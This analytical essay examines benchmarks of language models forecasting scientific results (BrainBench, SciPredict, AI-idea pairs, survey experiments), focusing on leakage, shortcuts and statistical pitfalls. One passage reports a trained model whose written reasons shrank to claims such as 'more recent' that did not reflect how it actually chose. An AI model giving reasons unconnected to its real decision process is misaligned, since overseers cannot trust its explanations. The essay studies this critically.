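The first bracket compares the two results given the background and methods, as a forecast would. The second compares how well the rest of the abstract follows from each result. Even after an editor has removed every contradiction, a closing sentence about treating a disease might fit the real finding slightly better. GPT-4's instructions list its earlier mistakes, which included edits that contradicted the conclusion or failed to change part of it. Experts checked the finished pairs, and the human participants also saw the closing sentences, but a model may detect a mismatch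 too slight for a reader to notice.

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order, then tested them on reversed BrainBench abstracts. These models did as well as models trained on normal text, and the largest of them beat the experts. A reversed model reads the conclusion first and the methods last, so it never predicts a result from a method. It can still use the connection between the two, because the probability of a whole text is in principle the same whether one calculates it from the start or from the end. The comparison measures which complete abstract is more likely to appear in the neuroscience literature, which depends both on how brains work and on what neuroscientists choose to test and publish.

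Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, although still smaller models did worse. One might expect size to matter more if the task required long reasoning. Models tuned for conversation did worse than their base versions. The same abstracts tended to be difficult for different models. The average correlation in difficulty was 0.75 between two models and only 0.15 between a model and the experts. Models would agree in this way whether they had learned the same publishing habits or the same facts.

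The researchers attribute the scores to patterns in the literature. Luo and colleagues suspect that prediction in neuroscience depends on "many noisy intertwined signals across subfields", in which case step-by-step reasoning would not help. Luo, Sun and Love suggest that many discoveries may be largely "iterations of noisy signals from decades of scientific literature". If so, a model that knows the patterns can forecast the next typical paper. A laboratory would still need to know how well the model predicts experiments that break the pattern and those that were never published. Luo and colleagues also warn that scientists might drop studies whose expected results conflict with a model's prediction, even though the conflict might point to an error in the literature.

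### SciPredict's harder questions

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also draws on published work, but most of its questions require a forecaster to state the result instead of recognising it. The benchmark has 405 questions, half from biology and a quarter each from physics and chemistry. Specialists chose papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025, which the researchers say is after the models' knowledge cutoffs. For each paper, the specialists described the experiment and the measurements, then wrote a question and its answer. Reviewers removed simulations and any questions that were ambiguous or whose descriptions gave away the answer.

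SciPredict has 162 multiple-choice questions, 131 free-form questions and 112 that ask for a number. The researchers tested 15 models with web search switched off, and a separate group of experts answered questions in their own subfields. The models scored between 14% and 26%, and the experts scored about 20%. The table shows scores for the experts and four of the models when they saw only the description of the experiment. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

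| Forecaster | Multiple choice | Free-form | Numerical | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.2% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5% | 17.8% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.8% | 17.3% | 12.5% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 10.9% | 8.6% | 14.7% |
| Human experts | 26.5% | 22.1% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Random guessing | 25–33% | varies | varies | at least 10–13% |

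Each multiple-choice question has three or four options, so guessing scores between 25% and 33%. The experts scored 26.5%, no better than guessing. With 162 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points, so Gemini 3 Pro clearly beats guessing if most questions have four options, but not if most have three. A forecaster that guessed on these questions and got everything else wrong would still score 10–13% overall, not far below the weakest model.

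Free-form questions have no single chance level. A language model marks each answer against a list of statements that a correct answer must contain. For one question, the forecaster has to state whether palladium oxide plays a direct part in a reaction, and a coin flip would be right half the time. Another question is about how the flow and temperature of a beam of cold atoms change when the researchers increase the laser power of the trap. Someone guessing at random among "rises", "falls" and "hardly changes" for each would be right one time in nine. A question about dopamine and fear in mice requires seven statements. A forecaster with an 80% chance of getting each one right would get all seven only 21% of the time, if its errors were independent. With partial credit, Gemini 3 Pro's free-form score rises from 22% to 38% and the experts' from 22% to 36%.

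The chance of guessing a numerical answer correctly depends on the width of the accepted range and on how much the guesser already knows. In one question, about the drift of a light modulator, the answer has to fall between 7.2 and 8.8 decibels. Someone who spread guesses evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100 decibels would be right 3% of the time. Another question, about how quickly charge rearranges in a light-sensitive electrode, has an answer of 0.0022 seconds, give or take 0.002. Guesses spread in the same way from 0.0001 to 10 seconds would be right 26% of the time.

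The question format affects the score even when the experiment stays the same. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and had the models answer in their own words, accuracy fell for nearly every model.

### Knowing which results are predictable

After answering, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment, and their ratings separated the questions well.

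| Experts' rating | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (impossible without the experiment) | 65 | 2 (3%) |
| 2 | 135 | 8 (6%) |
| 3 | 49 | 6 (12%) |
| 4 | 107 | 29 (27%) |
| 5 (very feasible) | 49 | 37 (76%) |

When the experts also had a list of relevant background facts, their accuracy on the top group rose to 80%. The experts got 37 of their 82 correct answers from those 49 questions and were right 13% of the time on the rest. Despite its low average accuracy, a forecaster like this could be useful to a researcher who trusted it only on the questions it rated feasible.

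Sehwag and colleagues report that the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however feasible they judged a question to be. Individual models' ratings were somewhat more informative. GPT-5.2 was right on 9% of the roughly 64 questions it rated 2 and on 23% of the roughly 300 it rated 4. But it gave numerical questions an average rating of 2.8 and multiple-choice questions about 4, so part of this difference comes from combining an easier format with a harder one, the effect that Hamill and Juras demonstrated with their two islands. The experts' accuracy was below 27% in every format but 76% on the questions they rated most feasible, so combining formats can't explain their results.

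One expert's published answer shows that a question can be "feasible" because an earlier result is known. The question asked for a ratio that physicists had measured in collisions between gold nuclei. The expert knew that an earlier run of the same experiment had found about 0.4 and answered 0.4, which was correct because the accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. Repeating the last known value is a sensible forecast, but it takes little judgement about the new experiment. The expert also cited particular figures in earlier papers, so they probably had the papers to hand, while the models could not search for them.

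### Why the scores are so far apart

On BrainBench, the models' skill score relative to random guessing was 63% and the experts' was 27%. On SciPredict's multiple-choice questions, assuming four options, Gemini 3 Pro's skill score was 15% and the experts' was 2%. Both benchmarks use recent published experiments, and the older, weaker models tested on BrainBench had the higher score. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the larger models on BrainBench. Llama 3.1, a later model of similar size, did worse than chance on SciPredict's multiple-choice questions.

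The wrong answers probably account for much of the gap. In BrainBench, the right answer is the text that the researchers published, and the wrong one is an edit of it. In SciPredict, specialists wrote all the options, and reviewers checked that the wrong ones would follow from reasonable but mistaken assumptions and that each question was suitably difficult. The scoring also differs. SciPredict asks models for an answer, which Luo and colleagues warn can give less reliable judgements than comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two texts. Applying BrainBench's perplexity method to SciPredict's options would show how much the scoring method matters.

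The gap makes it hard to say how well language models "predict experiments". Scores on questions about published experiments can be as far apart as 81% and 13%, depending on whether the forecaster has to recognise a finding or give a number within a narrow range.

### How much SciPredict still leaks

A benchmark can have base rate leakage even if models score low on it. One multiple-choice question describes a study of how social tolerance relates to problem-solving in two species of capuchin monkey. The options are that the species are the same on both, or that white-faced capuchins are higher on both, lower on both, or more tolerant but worse at solving problems. A forecaster that expects papers to report a difference can discard the first option. If it also expects the researchers to have found that tolerance and problem-solving go together, it can discard the last, which leaves a 50%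 chance of being right without knowing anything about either species. If 45% of the questions allowed the same elimination, this strategy would score 36% on four-option questions, as Gemini 3 Pro did.

On other questions, this habit leads to the wrong answer. One question is about three copper catalysts that break down hydrogen peroxide. The hoped-for answer is that all three speed up the reaction from the start, but in the correct option, the reaction at 0 °C was at first slower with one of the catalysts than with none. The palladium oxide question also has a negative answer. SciPredict therefore contains some results that a forecaster expecting success would get wrong, but Sehwag and colleagues do not report how many, or how a forecaster that always picked the hoped-for result would score.

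Numerical questions leak less, because guessing that a treatment worked gives the direction of the effect but not its size. In one question, the model must estimate how much a drug improved tendon healing in rats compared with the carrier gel alone, and any difference from 4 to 6 points on a scale of tissue damage counts as correct. A model that has learned the typical size of published effects would have some advantage, but usually a small one when the accepted range is narrow.

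The background facts may introduce a different leak. Specialists picked these facts for each question, and adding them raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points on average. Nearly all the models benefited even from facts they could already state when asked. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that restating known facts draws attention to the relevant ones and reduces ambiguity. But the specialists knew the results when they chose the facts, so their choices could be hints. In the capuchin question, the list includes the brown species' notable social tolerance, which points towards the correct option. The models' own lists of background facts usually lowered their accuracy. A fairer test would use lists from specialists who had not seen the results. The scores in the table avoid this problem because they come from questions without the background facts.

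All 405 experiments had a result that somebody thought worth writing up, and the specialists favoured papers with clear protocols and outcomes. Preprints were eligible, so peer review was not required, but the benchmark could not include experiments that a laboratory abandoned after a null result. SciPredict therefore doesn't show whether a model would have predicted those failures. Its low scores also don't show that a model would choose experiments badly, because a forecaster that expected the tendon drug to bring a 3-point improvement would get the question wrong but be right to recommend the experiment.

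## Choosing the better of two AI research ideas

A laboratory deciding what to run next often needs to know only which of its ideas will work better, not the exact result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this choice. A forecaster reads a research goal and descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to ignore its safety rules), and predicts which one scored better.

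The methods and scores come from papers at major conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, extracted the results and paired methods only within the same paper, because scores from different papers can reflect different experimental settings. The winner of a pair is the method that did better on more benchmarks. Wen and colleagues discarded ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Student annotators checked the test pairs against the original papers, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking.

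This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model with a knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024, and at least one method in each test pair appeared after that date. For each pair, a search program looked for earlier papers on similar methods or their components and gave the model summaries of them. With these summaries, GPT-4.1 scored 51.4%. After fine-tuning (further training) on the winners of the 6,000 training pairs, it scored 77.0%.

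Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics. On 45 test pairs, the trained system was right 29 times (64.4%) and the experts' majority vote was right 22 times (48.9%). The human score rises to 27 (60%) if only the best expert on each topic is counted, but that figure is biased upward because Wen and colleagues chose the best experts by their scores on the same pairs.

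A lead of seven pairs is weak evidence that the system predicts better than the experts. If the system's errors were unrelated to the experts', the system would be right and the experts wrong on about 15 pairs, and the reverse would happen on about 8. Two equally good forecasters would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

### Why coin flips score 25%

Language models often favour an option because of its position. Wen and colleagues therefore asked about every pair twice, reversing the order of the two methods, and counted the model as correct only if it picked the winner both times. A forecaster that flips a coin for each question scores 25% on average (0.5 × 0.5). One that always picks the first method scores zero, and one that picks a method at random for each pair and keeps that choice when the order is reversed scores 50% on average. In general, a forecaster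 with no skill that changes its pick on a share i of the pairs when the order is reversed scores (1 − i)/2 on average.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as performing "no better than random guessing". For GPT-4.1, which scored 51.4%, this is true only if the model almost never contradicted itself when the two ideas were swapped. Whenever it did, one of its two answers was right, so its ordinary accuracy, averaged over both orders, is its score plus i/2, where i is the share of pairs on which it contradicted itself. The researchers don't report i, but a model's score limits what its ordinary accuracy could be.

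| Model | Score when both answers must be right | Possible range of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 51.4% | 51.4–75.7% |
| GPT-4.1, trained on winners | 77.0% | 77.0–88.5% |
| GPT-4.1, trained on reasoning | 48.0% | 48.0–74.0% |
| GPT-3.5, untrained | 45.0% | 45.0–72.5% |
| GPT-3.5, trained on winners | 53.7% | 53.7–76.9% |

The truth probably lies between two extremes. In one, the untrained GPT-4.1 was guessing, and training taught it to judge ideas. In the other, it already had an ordinary accuracy of 76%, and training mostly taught it to give the same answer twice.

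A model's score can rise greatly because its answers become more consistent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that Qwen3, a small open model, scored 2.7% before training and 63.4% after on a slightly larger version of the same test. A model could hardly misjudge 97% of the pairs, so the untrained version was almost certainly choosing by the order in which the ideas appeared.

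The experts answered each question only once, so guessing would have earned them 50%. The system was scored under a stricter rule, which makes its lead over the experts more impressive but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about that lead.

### Spotting the authors' own method

Most of these pairs come from papers that introduce a new method, so a forecaster might score well just by picking the paper's own method. Requiring the same answer when the two ideas are swapped doesn't prevent this, because the forecaster would pick that method in either order.

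Wen and colleagues do not report how often the paper's own method won, but several of their choices probably made it common among the winners. A paper that compares its own method with four baselines yields ten pairs, four of which include its own method. If all four baselines appeared before June 2024, the other six pairs fail the date rule, so every remaining pair includes the paper's own method. If one baseline is recent, seven pairs remain, and four of them include the paper's own method. The date rule, which is meant to prevent contamination, therefore increases the share of pairs where this shortcut works.

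The researchers also filtered out papers on "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic, to keep only papers that test methods. The excluded papers are a likely place to find an old baseline beating its successors. Deciding each pair by a majority of benchmarks makes a paper's own method win more often still. If it wins each benchmark with an independent probability of 80%, it wins a majority of three with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%.

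Other computational fields give some idea of how often a new method wins. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examined methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. In the papers that introduced the methods, the newer one beat the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons (95%). When later researchers who had developed neither method compared the same pairs, the newer one won 64% of the time. A forecaster that always picked the newer method would be about 30 percentage points less accurate on these neutral comparisons than on the original ones.

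Buchka and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. For example, researchers tend to look for a bug when their own method does badly, but they may accept a bad result from a competitor's method. Combining results also raised the newer method's win rate. In the papers that introduced the newer method, it won 83% of the individual substudies and 95% of the overall rankings.

An earlier survey, *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013), found a less lopsided pattern in 43 papers that introduced methods for sorting data into categories. No paper presented its method as worse than the alternatives, but only about a third claimed it was more accurate in general. The rest called it about as accurate, with or without another advantage such as speed.

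A score of 77% would be poor if the authors' method won 95% of the benchmark's pairs, because always picking that method would score 95%. If it won 60%, this shortcut could explain only part of the score.

A forecaster also needs some way to recognise the authors' method. Authors often describe competing methods briefly and unfavourably, so Wen and colleagues removed that obvious clue by describing each baseline from the paper that first proposed it. However, the research goal is a list of benchmarks that the new method's authors chose for their own work, so their method may fit it more closely. GPT-4.1's training data may also cover the baseline, but not a method published after the data ends. The model couldn't learn from the training pairs to use unfamiliarity as a clue, because both methods in each pair predate the cutoff, but it could learn to favour a method that looks like an improvement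 on the other.

### Evidence for and against the shortcut

Training on the winner alone raised the score to 77.0%, but training on written reasoning left it at 48.0%. For the reasoning version, GPT-4.1 wrote several explanations for each training pair, and the researchers discarded those that reached the wrong answer and picked one of the rest at random. Letting a language model choose the explanation instead gave 47.8%. One would expect this pattern if the winners share features that are easy to learn but have little to do with why a method works. Another explanation, from Wen and colleagues, is that a model performing near chance often reaches the right answer for bad reasons, so its explanations teach little. Experienced researchers may also have sound hunches that they can't explain, so the failure of training on reasoning is only weak evidence that the model learned a shortcut.

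GPT-3.5 gained much less from the same training, rising from 45.0% to 53.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that the data contain no trivial shortcut, since a weaker model should be able to learn one. But recognising the authors' method may require knowledge of recent research. GPT-3.5's knowledge ends in September 2021, so many of the baselines would be as new to it as the methods that beat them.

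The best evidence against the shortcut of picking the paper's own method comes from splitting the test pairs by whether the newer or older idea won. A paper's own method is nearly always newer than its baselines, so a forecaster that favours it should do badly when the older idea wins. Suppose every pair includes the paper's own method, which wins 80% of the time, and a forecaster recognises and picks it in 90% of pairs and guesses consistently in the rest. The forecaster would score 77% overall, but 95% where the paper's method won and 5% where it lost. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer or older idea won. If most of the pairs include the paper's own method, the system must have been doing more than picking it.

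The tests for length and famous laboratory names are less useful for detecting this shortcut. A forecaster that always picked the authors' method would pass the laboratory-name test because it ignores names. It would also be equally accurate whether the longer or the shorter description won, unless authors' methods tend to have longer descriptions.

To look for shortcuts they hadn't thought of, Wen and colleagues repeatedly showed a language model five pairs and asked how the ideas their system preferred differed from the ones it rejected. This produced 500 possible shortcuts, such as "prefers the more mathematical idea". For each shortcut, the model went through every test pair and judged whether the winning idea had more of the feature. The researchers kept the 289 shortcuts that pointed to the winner in 25–75% of pairs. On average, the system's accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut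 was right and 68.5% where it was wrong. For 34 of the shortcuts, accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the shortcut was wrong.

Those figures rule out heavy reliance on any one of the 289 features. But the filter removed every feature that predicted the winner more than 75% of the time. If the authors' method won 85% of the pairs, a feature that identified that method perfectly would be among the 211 that the researchers discarded. The procedure could therefore test for this shortcut only if the shortcut predicted the winner at most 75% of the time, which is too low to explain a score of 77%.

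How closely an idea was tailored to a specific task or domain was one of the features that affected accuracy most, and closer tailoring is also a plausible sign that an idea is the authors' method. The system scored 80.6% when the winning idea was the more tailored of the two and 62.0% when it was the less tailored. Wen and colleagues argue that predicting when a specialised idea will fail is inherently harder, so 62% still shows some ability. They also acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the system relies on misleading features.

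The experts scored 49% on the 45 pairs. If the authors' method won most of these pairs and was easy to recognise, experts who favoured it should have scored higher. Either they didn't recognise it, they didn't trust it, or it won less often in this sample. Wen and colleagues call the sample a challenging subset, and their system also did worse on it than on the full test.

The recency test makes it unlikely that the system simply picks the authors' method, but this shortcut could still account for many of its correct answers. Wen and colleagues could settle this with data they already have by reporting accuracy separately for pairs the authors' method won, pairs it lost, and pairs that compared two baselines.

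### Thirty-three unpublished comparisons

Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes in full the project that these ideas came from. Each researcher in the project received a randomly assigned idea for a new way of prompting language models, written by either a human expert or a language model. Random assignment kept the researchers from choosing the most promising ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their assigned idea, and had to write a short paper about the results whether or not it worked.

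Some selection was still possible, because only 43 of the 66 people who joined the study finished it. Si and colleagues attribute one withdrawal to an idea that was too vague to carry out and the others to personal reasons. If that is right, the outcomes had little influence on which projects finished, unlike in a sample of conference papers.

The system had to choose between each new idea and its baseline. Wen and colleagues excluded ties, which left 33 pairs from 35 ideas. The system chose correctly in 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 78%). A forecaster that picked one method at random in each pair and stuck with it would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time.

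Each pair sets a new idea against a baseline, so a forecaster could always pick the baseline or always pick the new idea. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the baseline won. Always picking the baseline would match the system's accuracy if the baseline won 21 pairs, and would score 73% if it won 24. Always picking the new idea would score 73% if the baseline won only 9. The system beats both strategies only if the baseline won 13 to 20 pairs.

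Reviewers' ratings of the new ideas make it plausible that baselines won a large share of the pairs. Si and colleagues had reviewers rate effectiveness from 1 to 10, where 3 meant mostly on par with the baselines, 5 meant mixed results with small gains, and 6 meant noticeable improvements in some settings. The 19 completed human ideas averaged 4.8 and the 24 AI-generated ones averaged 4.1. These ratings can't be converted into a count of wins, since a method that is barely better on most benchmarks wins its pair but gets a low rating. They also cover a few more projects than the 35 ideas in the test.

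The missing count of pairs that the new idea won would also help show what the system learned from published papers. If the system learned only to pick the newer idea, it would do so in all 33 pairs, and its 21 correct answers would be the 21 pairs that the new idea won. If the new idea won only 12 pairs, the system must have correctly chosen the baseline at least 9 times, which a simple preference for new methods could not explain.

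Even a modest ability to predict these outcomes would be useful, because expert reviewers seem to have had very little. Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers gave the AI-generated ideas an average expected effectiveness score of 6.0. After the experiments, the average was 4.1. The average for the human ideas barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78, but the errors on individual ideas were large. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02 for the human ideas and 0.17 for the AI-generated ones.

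A laboratory ranking its own proposals faces a different choice from the one in this test, because it has to compare two new ideas. Favoring the proposed method doesn't help, since both ideas are proposed methods. An accuracy of 63.6% against baselines, even if it reflects real skill, may not carry over to that choice.

### Pairs from leaderboards

Mule and colleagues instead drew their pairs from results on Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods on a leaderboard for each benchmark. Most of the paired methods come from different papers, so each is usually its authors' own method, which removes much of the authors' advantage. The researchers paired methods from the same leaderboard and period, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations, which excluded pairs with the closest scores.

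The dataset contains 11,488 pairs, including 869 for testing. Mule and colleagues used the same scoring rule as Wen and colleagues, and they state that random guessing scores 25%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 77.1% after training only on the winner of each pair. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without training on the task.

Newer methods have a large advantage on a leaderboard, partly because the field progresses and partly because of publication bias. The table compares the trained Qwen3 with a forecaster that always picks the newer idea. When both ideas are from the same year, the forecaster picks one at random and keeps that choice.

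| Outcome | Test pairs | Always the newer idea | Trained Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer idea won | 482 | 100% | 84.9% |
| Older idea won | 185 | 0% | 69.7% |
| Both from the same year | 202 | 50% | 65.4% |
| All pairs | 869 | 67.1% | 77.1% |

A forecaster that knows the dates can beat GPT-5 by 6 points by always picking the newer idea. The descriptions omit the dates, but a model can often guess a method's age from the techniques it uses. The trained Qwen3 clearly does more than pick the newer idea, because it is right on 70% of the pairs that the older idea won. Its 65% accuracy on pairs from the same year is perhaps the best measure of what it can do without dates, and is well above the 50% that a perfectly consistent guesser would get.

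Mule and colleagues checked for sensitivity to recency, length and paraphrasing, but not for a preference for a paper's own method. Some pairs do come from a single paper, including 170 training pairs from which the researchers extracted the authors' explanations of the results. The larger concern is that training and test methods come from the same years and often from the same leaderboards. A model could learn which kinds of method tend to lead a particular leaderboard and apply that to test methods it hasn't seen in training. Qwen3's pretraining data may also have included the results, which can't be ruled out because its developers have not published its knowledge cutoff.

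Scores fell sharply in a test designed to reduce both problems. It used 705 pairs from leaderboards outside language processing, with results from 2024 or later. The model trained only on which idea won scored 45.7%, GPT-5 scored 46.0%, and the best trained model scored 49.1%. If the best trained model contradicted itself on 15% of these pairs, it would have scored 42.5% without any skill. On the 52 pairs whose papers all dated from 2025 or later, it was right on 30 and GPT-5 on 25, a difference too small to show which is better.

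The trained models did better on the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected, and the best scored 67.5% without a search program. That model was trained mostly on comparisons between papers, so its score is unlikely to come from spotting an author's own method among baselines. A preference for newer-looking ideas could still have helped, since the authors' method is usually the newer of the two.

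Training that rewarded correct answers had taught this model to write out reasons before answering. Over time, its reasons shrank to superficial claims, such as that one idea was "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. But its accuracy on the leaderboard test was similar whether the newer idea won (76%) or the older one did (73%), so its stated reasons were a poor guide to how it chose.

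Leaderboards, like conference papers, leave out most methods that failed before anyone published a score. To include these failures, researchers have to run experiments specifically for the forecast and keep every result.

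## Survey experiments recorded whether or not they were published

A benchmark can also include failures by drawing on a programme that keeps the data from its experiments even when nobody writes them up. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) takes this approach. The archive built for the paper contains 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The paper tests how well GPT-4, a model from 2023, could predict those effects.

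### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different text, and ask everyone the same question. The effect of a text is the difference it makes to the average answer. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 stand in for the participants. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, explains that they gave the model a description of a hypothetical respondent, one of the texts and the survey question, and asked it to estimate how that person would answer. They did this for many respondents in every condition and averaged the answers:

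predicted effect = average simulated answer in the treatment condition − average simulated answer in the reference condition.

Suppose respondents rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. If the simulated respondents average 52 after a neutral text and 58 after a persuasive one, the predicted effect is 6 points. The researchers compare this with the effect measured among the real participants.

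A model can predict a treatment's effect correctly even if it gets the level of support wrong. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) shows that when the simulated and real respondents have the same mix of characteristics, the error in a simulated effect is the error in the treatment condition minus the error in the reference condition. A model that overstates support by 5 points in both conditions therefore still predicts the effect exactly.

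Nobody asks the model whether the experiment worked, so it can't score well by always predicting success. But the purpose of a persuasive text is usually obvious. A model that shifts every simulated answer toward the text's position will often get the sign of the effect right, but it will also predict effects for texts that had none.

### What the archive includes

The archive draws mainly on TESS, the survey programme that Franco and colleagues studied. Experiments could enter the archive whether or not they succeeded, so it contains many null results. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the released data. They looked at 156 comparisons from 51 of the experiments where the original researchers had stated a hypothesis about the comparison. The difference was not statistically significant in 93 of them (60%).

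Selective publication would have changed this base rate. If researchers had published these comparisons at the rates Franco and colleagues found for whole experiments (62% of strong results and 21% of nulls), about 39 of the 63 significant results and 20 of the 93 others would have been published. Two thirds of the published comparisons would then be significant, and the best constant forecast would change from "no effect" to "effect".

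The data also include conditions that the papers leave out. According to *Survey Experiments Often Omit Conditions and Outcomes, Inflating False Positives*, 30% of papers based on TESS experiments report fewer conditions than the original questionnaires contained. The *Nature* data cover every pair of conditions. Hou and Wang counted 1,678 comparisons after removing duplicates that only reversed the order of the two conditions.

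Some selection remains, because TESS runs only the proposals that its reviewers choose. The archive is also limited to preregistered American studies whose materials a language model can read as text. This selection happens before the results exist, so it doesn't favour successes the way publication does. But the score applies only to proposals good enough to be selected in a competition. An AI agent that generates hundreds of ideas would probably produce a weaker set, with more null results.

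### Agreement with the real effects

The findings first appeared in a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The main correlation is the same in both versions, but several other details differ.

| | 2024 draft | *Nature*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 70 | 70 |
| Effects | 476 | 469 |
| Participants | 105,165 | 119,330 |
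| Correlation with real effects | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Compared with human forecasters | Equal or better | Similar to pooled forecasts |
| Additional megastudies | 9, with 346 effects | 15, with 606 effects |

A correlation of 1 means the predicted and real effects lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in the real effects that the forecasts can account for after the best straight-line adjustment, so 0.85 corresponds to 72%. The draft's correlation after adjusting for measurement error was 0.91, which corresponds to 83%, but *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) says GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation after that adjustment.

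Memory of published results doesn't seem to explain the score. Ashokkumar and colleagues report that the correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or publicly posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. The draft put it at 0.90 for unpublished studies. A correlation also rises when the real effects vary more, so this doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 predicted those studies better.

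The draft described GPT-4 as "equaling or surpassing" human forecasters, while the *Nature* paper claims only that its accuracy was similar to that of their pooled forecasts. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with the human ones was more accurate than using either alone. The model and the people must therefore make partly different mistakes.

GPT-4 did much worse on megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once. Hou and Wang report a pooled correlation of 0.39 for these, which corresponds to 15% of the variation. Pooled expert forecasts did about as well as the model.

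GPT-4 also predicted effects that were too large. Its calibration slope was 0.56, meaning the real effect rose by 0.56 points on average for each extra point the model predicted. If the calibration line passes through zero, the 6-point prediction in the example above corresponds to a real effect of about 3.4 points.

The exaggeration varies between experiments. When Hou and Wang compared predicted and real effects pair by pair, giving each experiment equal weight, GPT-4's prediction was larger in only 52.9% of cases. This is compatible with the exaggeration in the slope, because large predictions influence a slope most, whereas an excess of half a point counts equally with an excess of ten in a tally of cases. Sampling noise also makes many real effects look bigger than they are, and so harder to exceed.

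A correction factor estimated for GPT-4 may not suit another model. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer model, to simulate an experiment that told U.S. participants that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message raised real participants' estimates of other people's support by 0.351 standard deviations, but raised simulated participants' estimates by only 0.065. Multiplying the simulated effect by the GPT-4 correction factor of 0.56 would make the prediction less accurate.

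### High correlations without skill inside a study

The correlation of 0.85 combines effects from many experiments, so differences between experiments can raise it, as with the forecasts for Hamill and Juras's two islands. For example, two studies might each test three messages. Participants in the first answer a question about a fact stated in the messages they have just seen, so the effects are large. Participants in the second say whether they intend to vote, and the effects are small.

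| Study | Message | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | A | 9 | 11 |
| Fact | B | 10 | 10 |
| Fact | C | 11 | 9 |
| Voting | D | 1 | 3 |
| Voting | E | 2 | 2 |
| Voting | F | 3 | 1 |

The correlation across all six messages is 0.92, but within each study the forecaster ranks the messages in exactly the wrong order, a correlation of −1. A campaign that used these forecasts to choose among a study's messages would pick the worst one.

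Real outcomes can differ by even more than this. The global warming message moved people's beliefs about others by 0.351 standard deviations, but moved their own intentions to speak out by only 0.007. A forecaster would predict that difference if it knew only that beliefs about a fact are easier to move than intentions. Knowing this doesn't help a researcher choose between two messages with the same aim.

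The choice of which condition counts as the treatment can also raise the correlation. Suppose four experiments each compare two texts, and the real effects are 2, 4, 2 and 4 points in favour of the more persuasive text. A forecaster can tell which text is more persuasive but not by how much, so it predicts 3 every time. Because the predictions don't vary, they have no correlation with the results. Swapping treatment and reference in the last two experiments changes the real effects to 2, 4, −2 and −4 and the predictions to 3, 3, −3 and −3. The correlation is then 0.95, even though the forecaster knows no more than before.

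Many survey experiments have no natural control group, so someone has to choose a reference condition arbitrarily. In their main analysis, Ashokkumar and colleagues sampled a reference condition and an outcome for each experiment. This prevents anyone from picking the arrangement that gives the highest score, and it keeps an experiment with many outcomes from dominating the result. However, sampling the reference condition at random makes some effects positive and others negative, which is what helped the forecaster that knew only the direction. It also doesn't remove differences between experiments. Averaging within-experiment correlations, as Hamill and Juras recommend for weather forecasts, would deal with those differences, but the estimates would be noisy for experiments with only a few conditions.

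The megastudies come closer to testing prediction within a single experiment. They average 40 effects each, compared with about seven in the main archive, and the treatments in a megastudy usually share an aim. If much of the main archive's score of 0.85 came from differences between experiments, one would expect a lower score on the megastudies, where it was 0.39.

The same fall could occur without any increase in the model's errors. In the main archive, the part of the effects that GPT-4 could predict made up 72% of the variance. If that part varied only a quarter as much among the treatments in a megastudy, and the unpredictable part stayed the same, the correlation would be

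√(0.25² × 0.72 / (0.25² × 0.72 + 0.28)) = 0.37.

Treatments with the same aim are harder to tell apart. A researcher choosing the best of several similar messages has to tell such treatments apart, so 0.39 is a better guide than 0.85 to how much GPT-4 would help.

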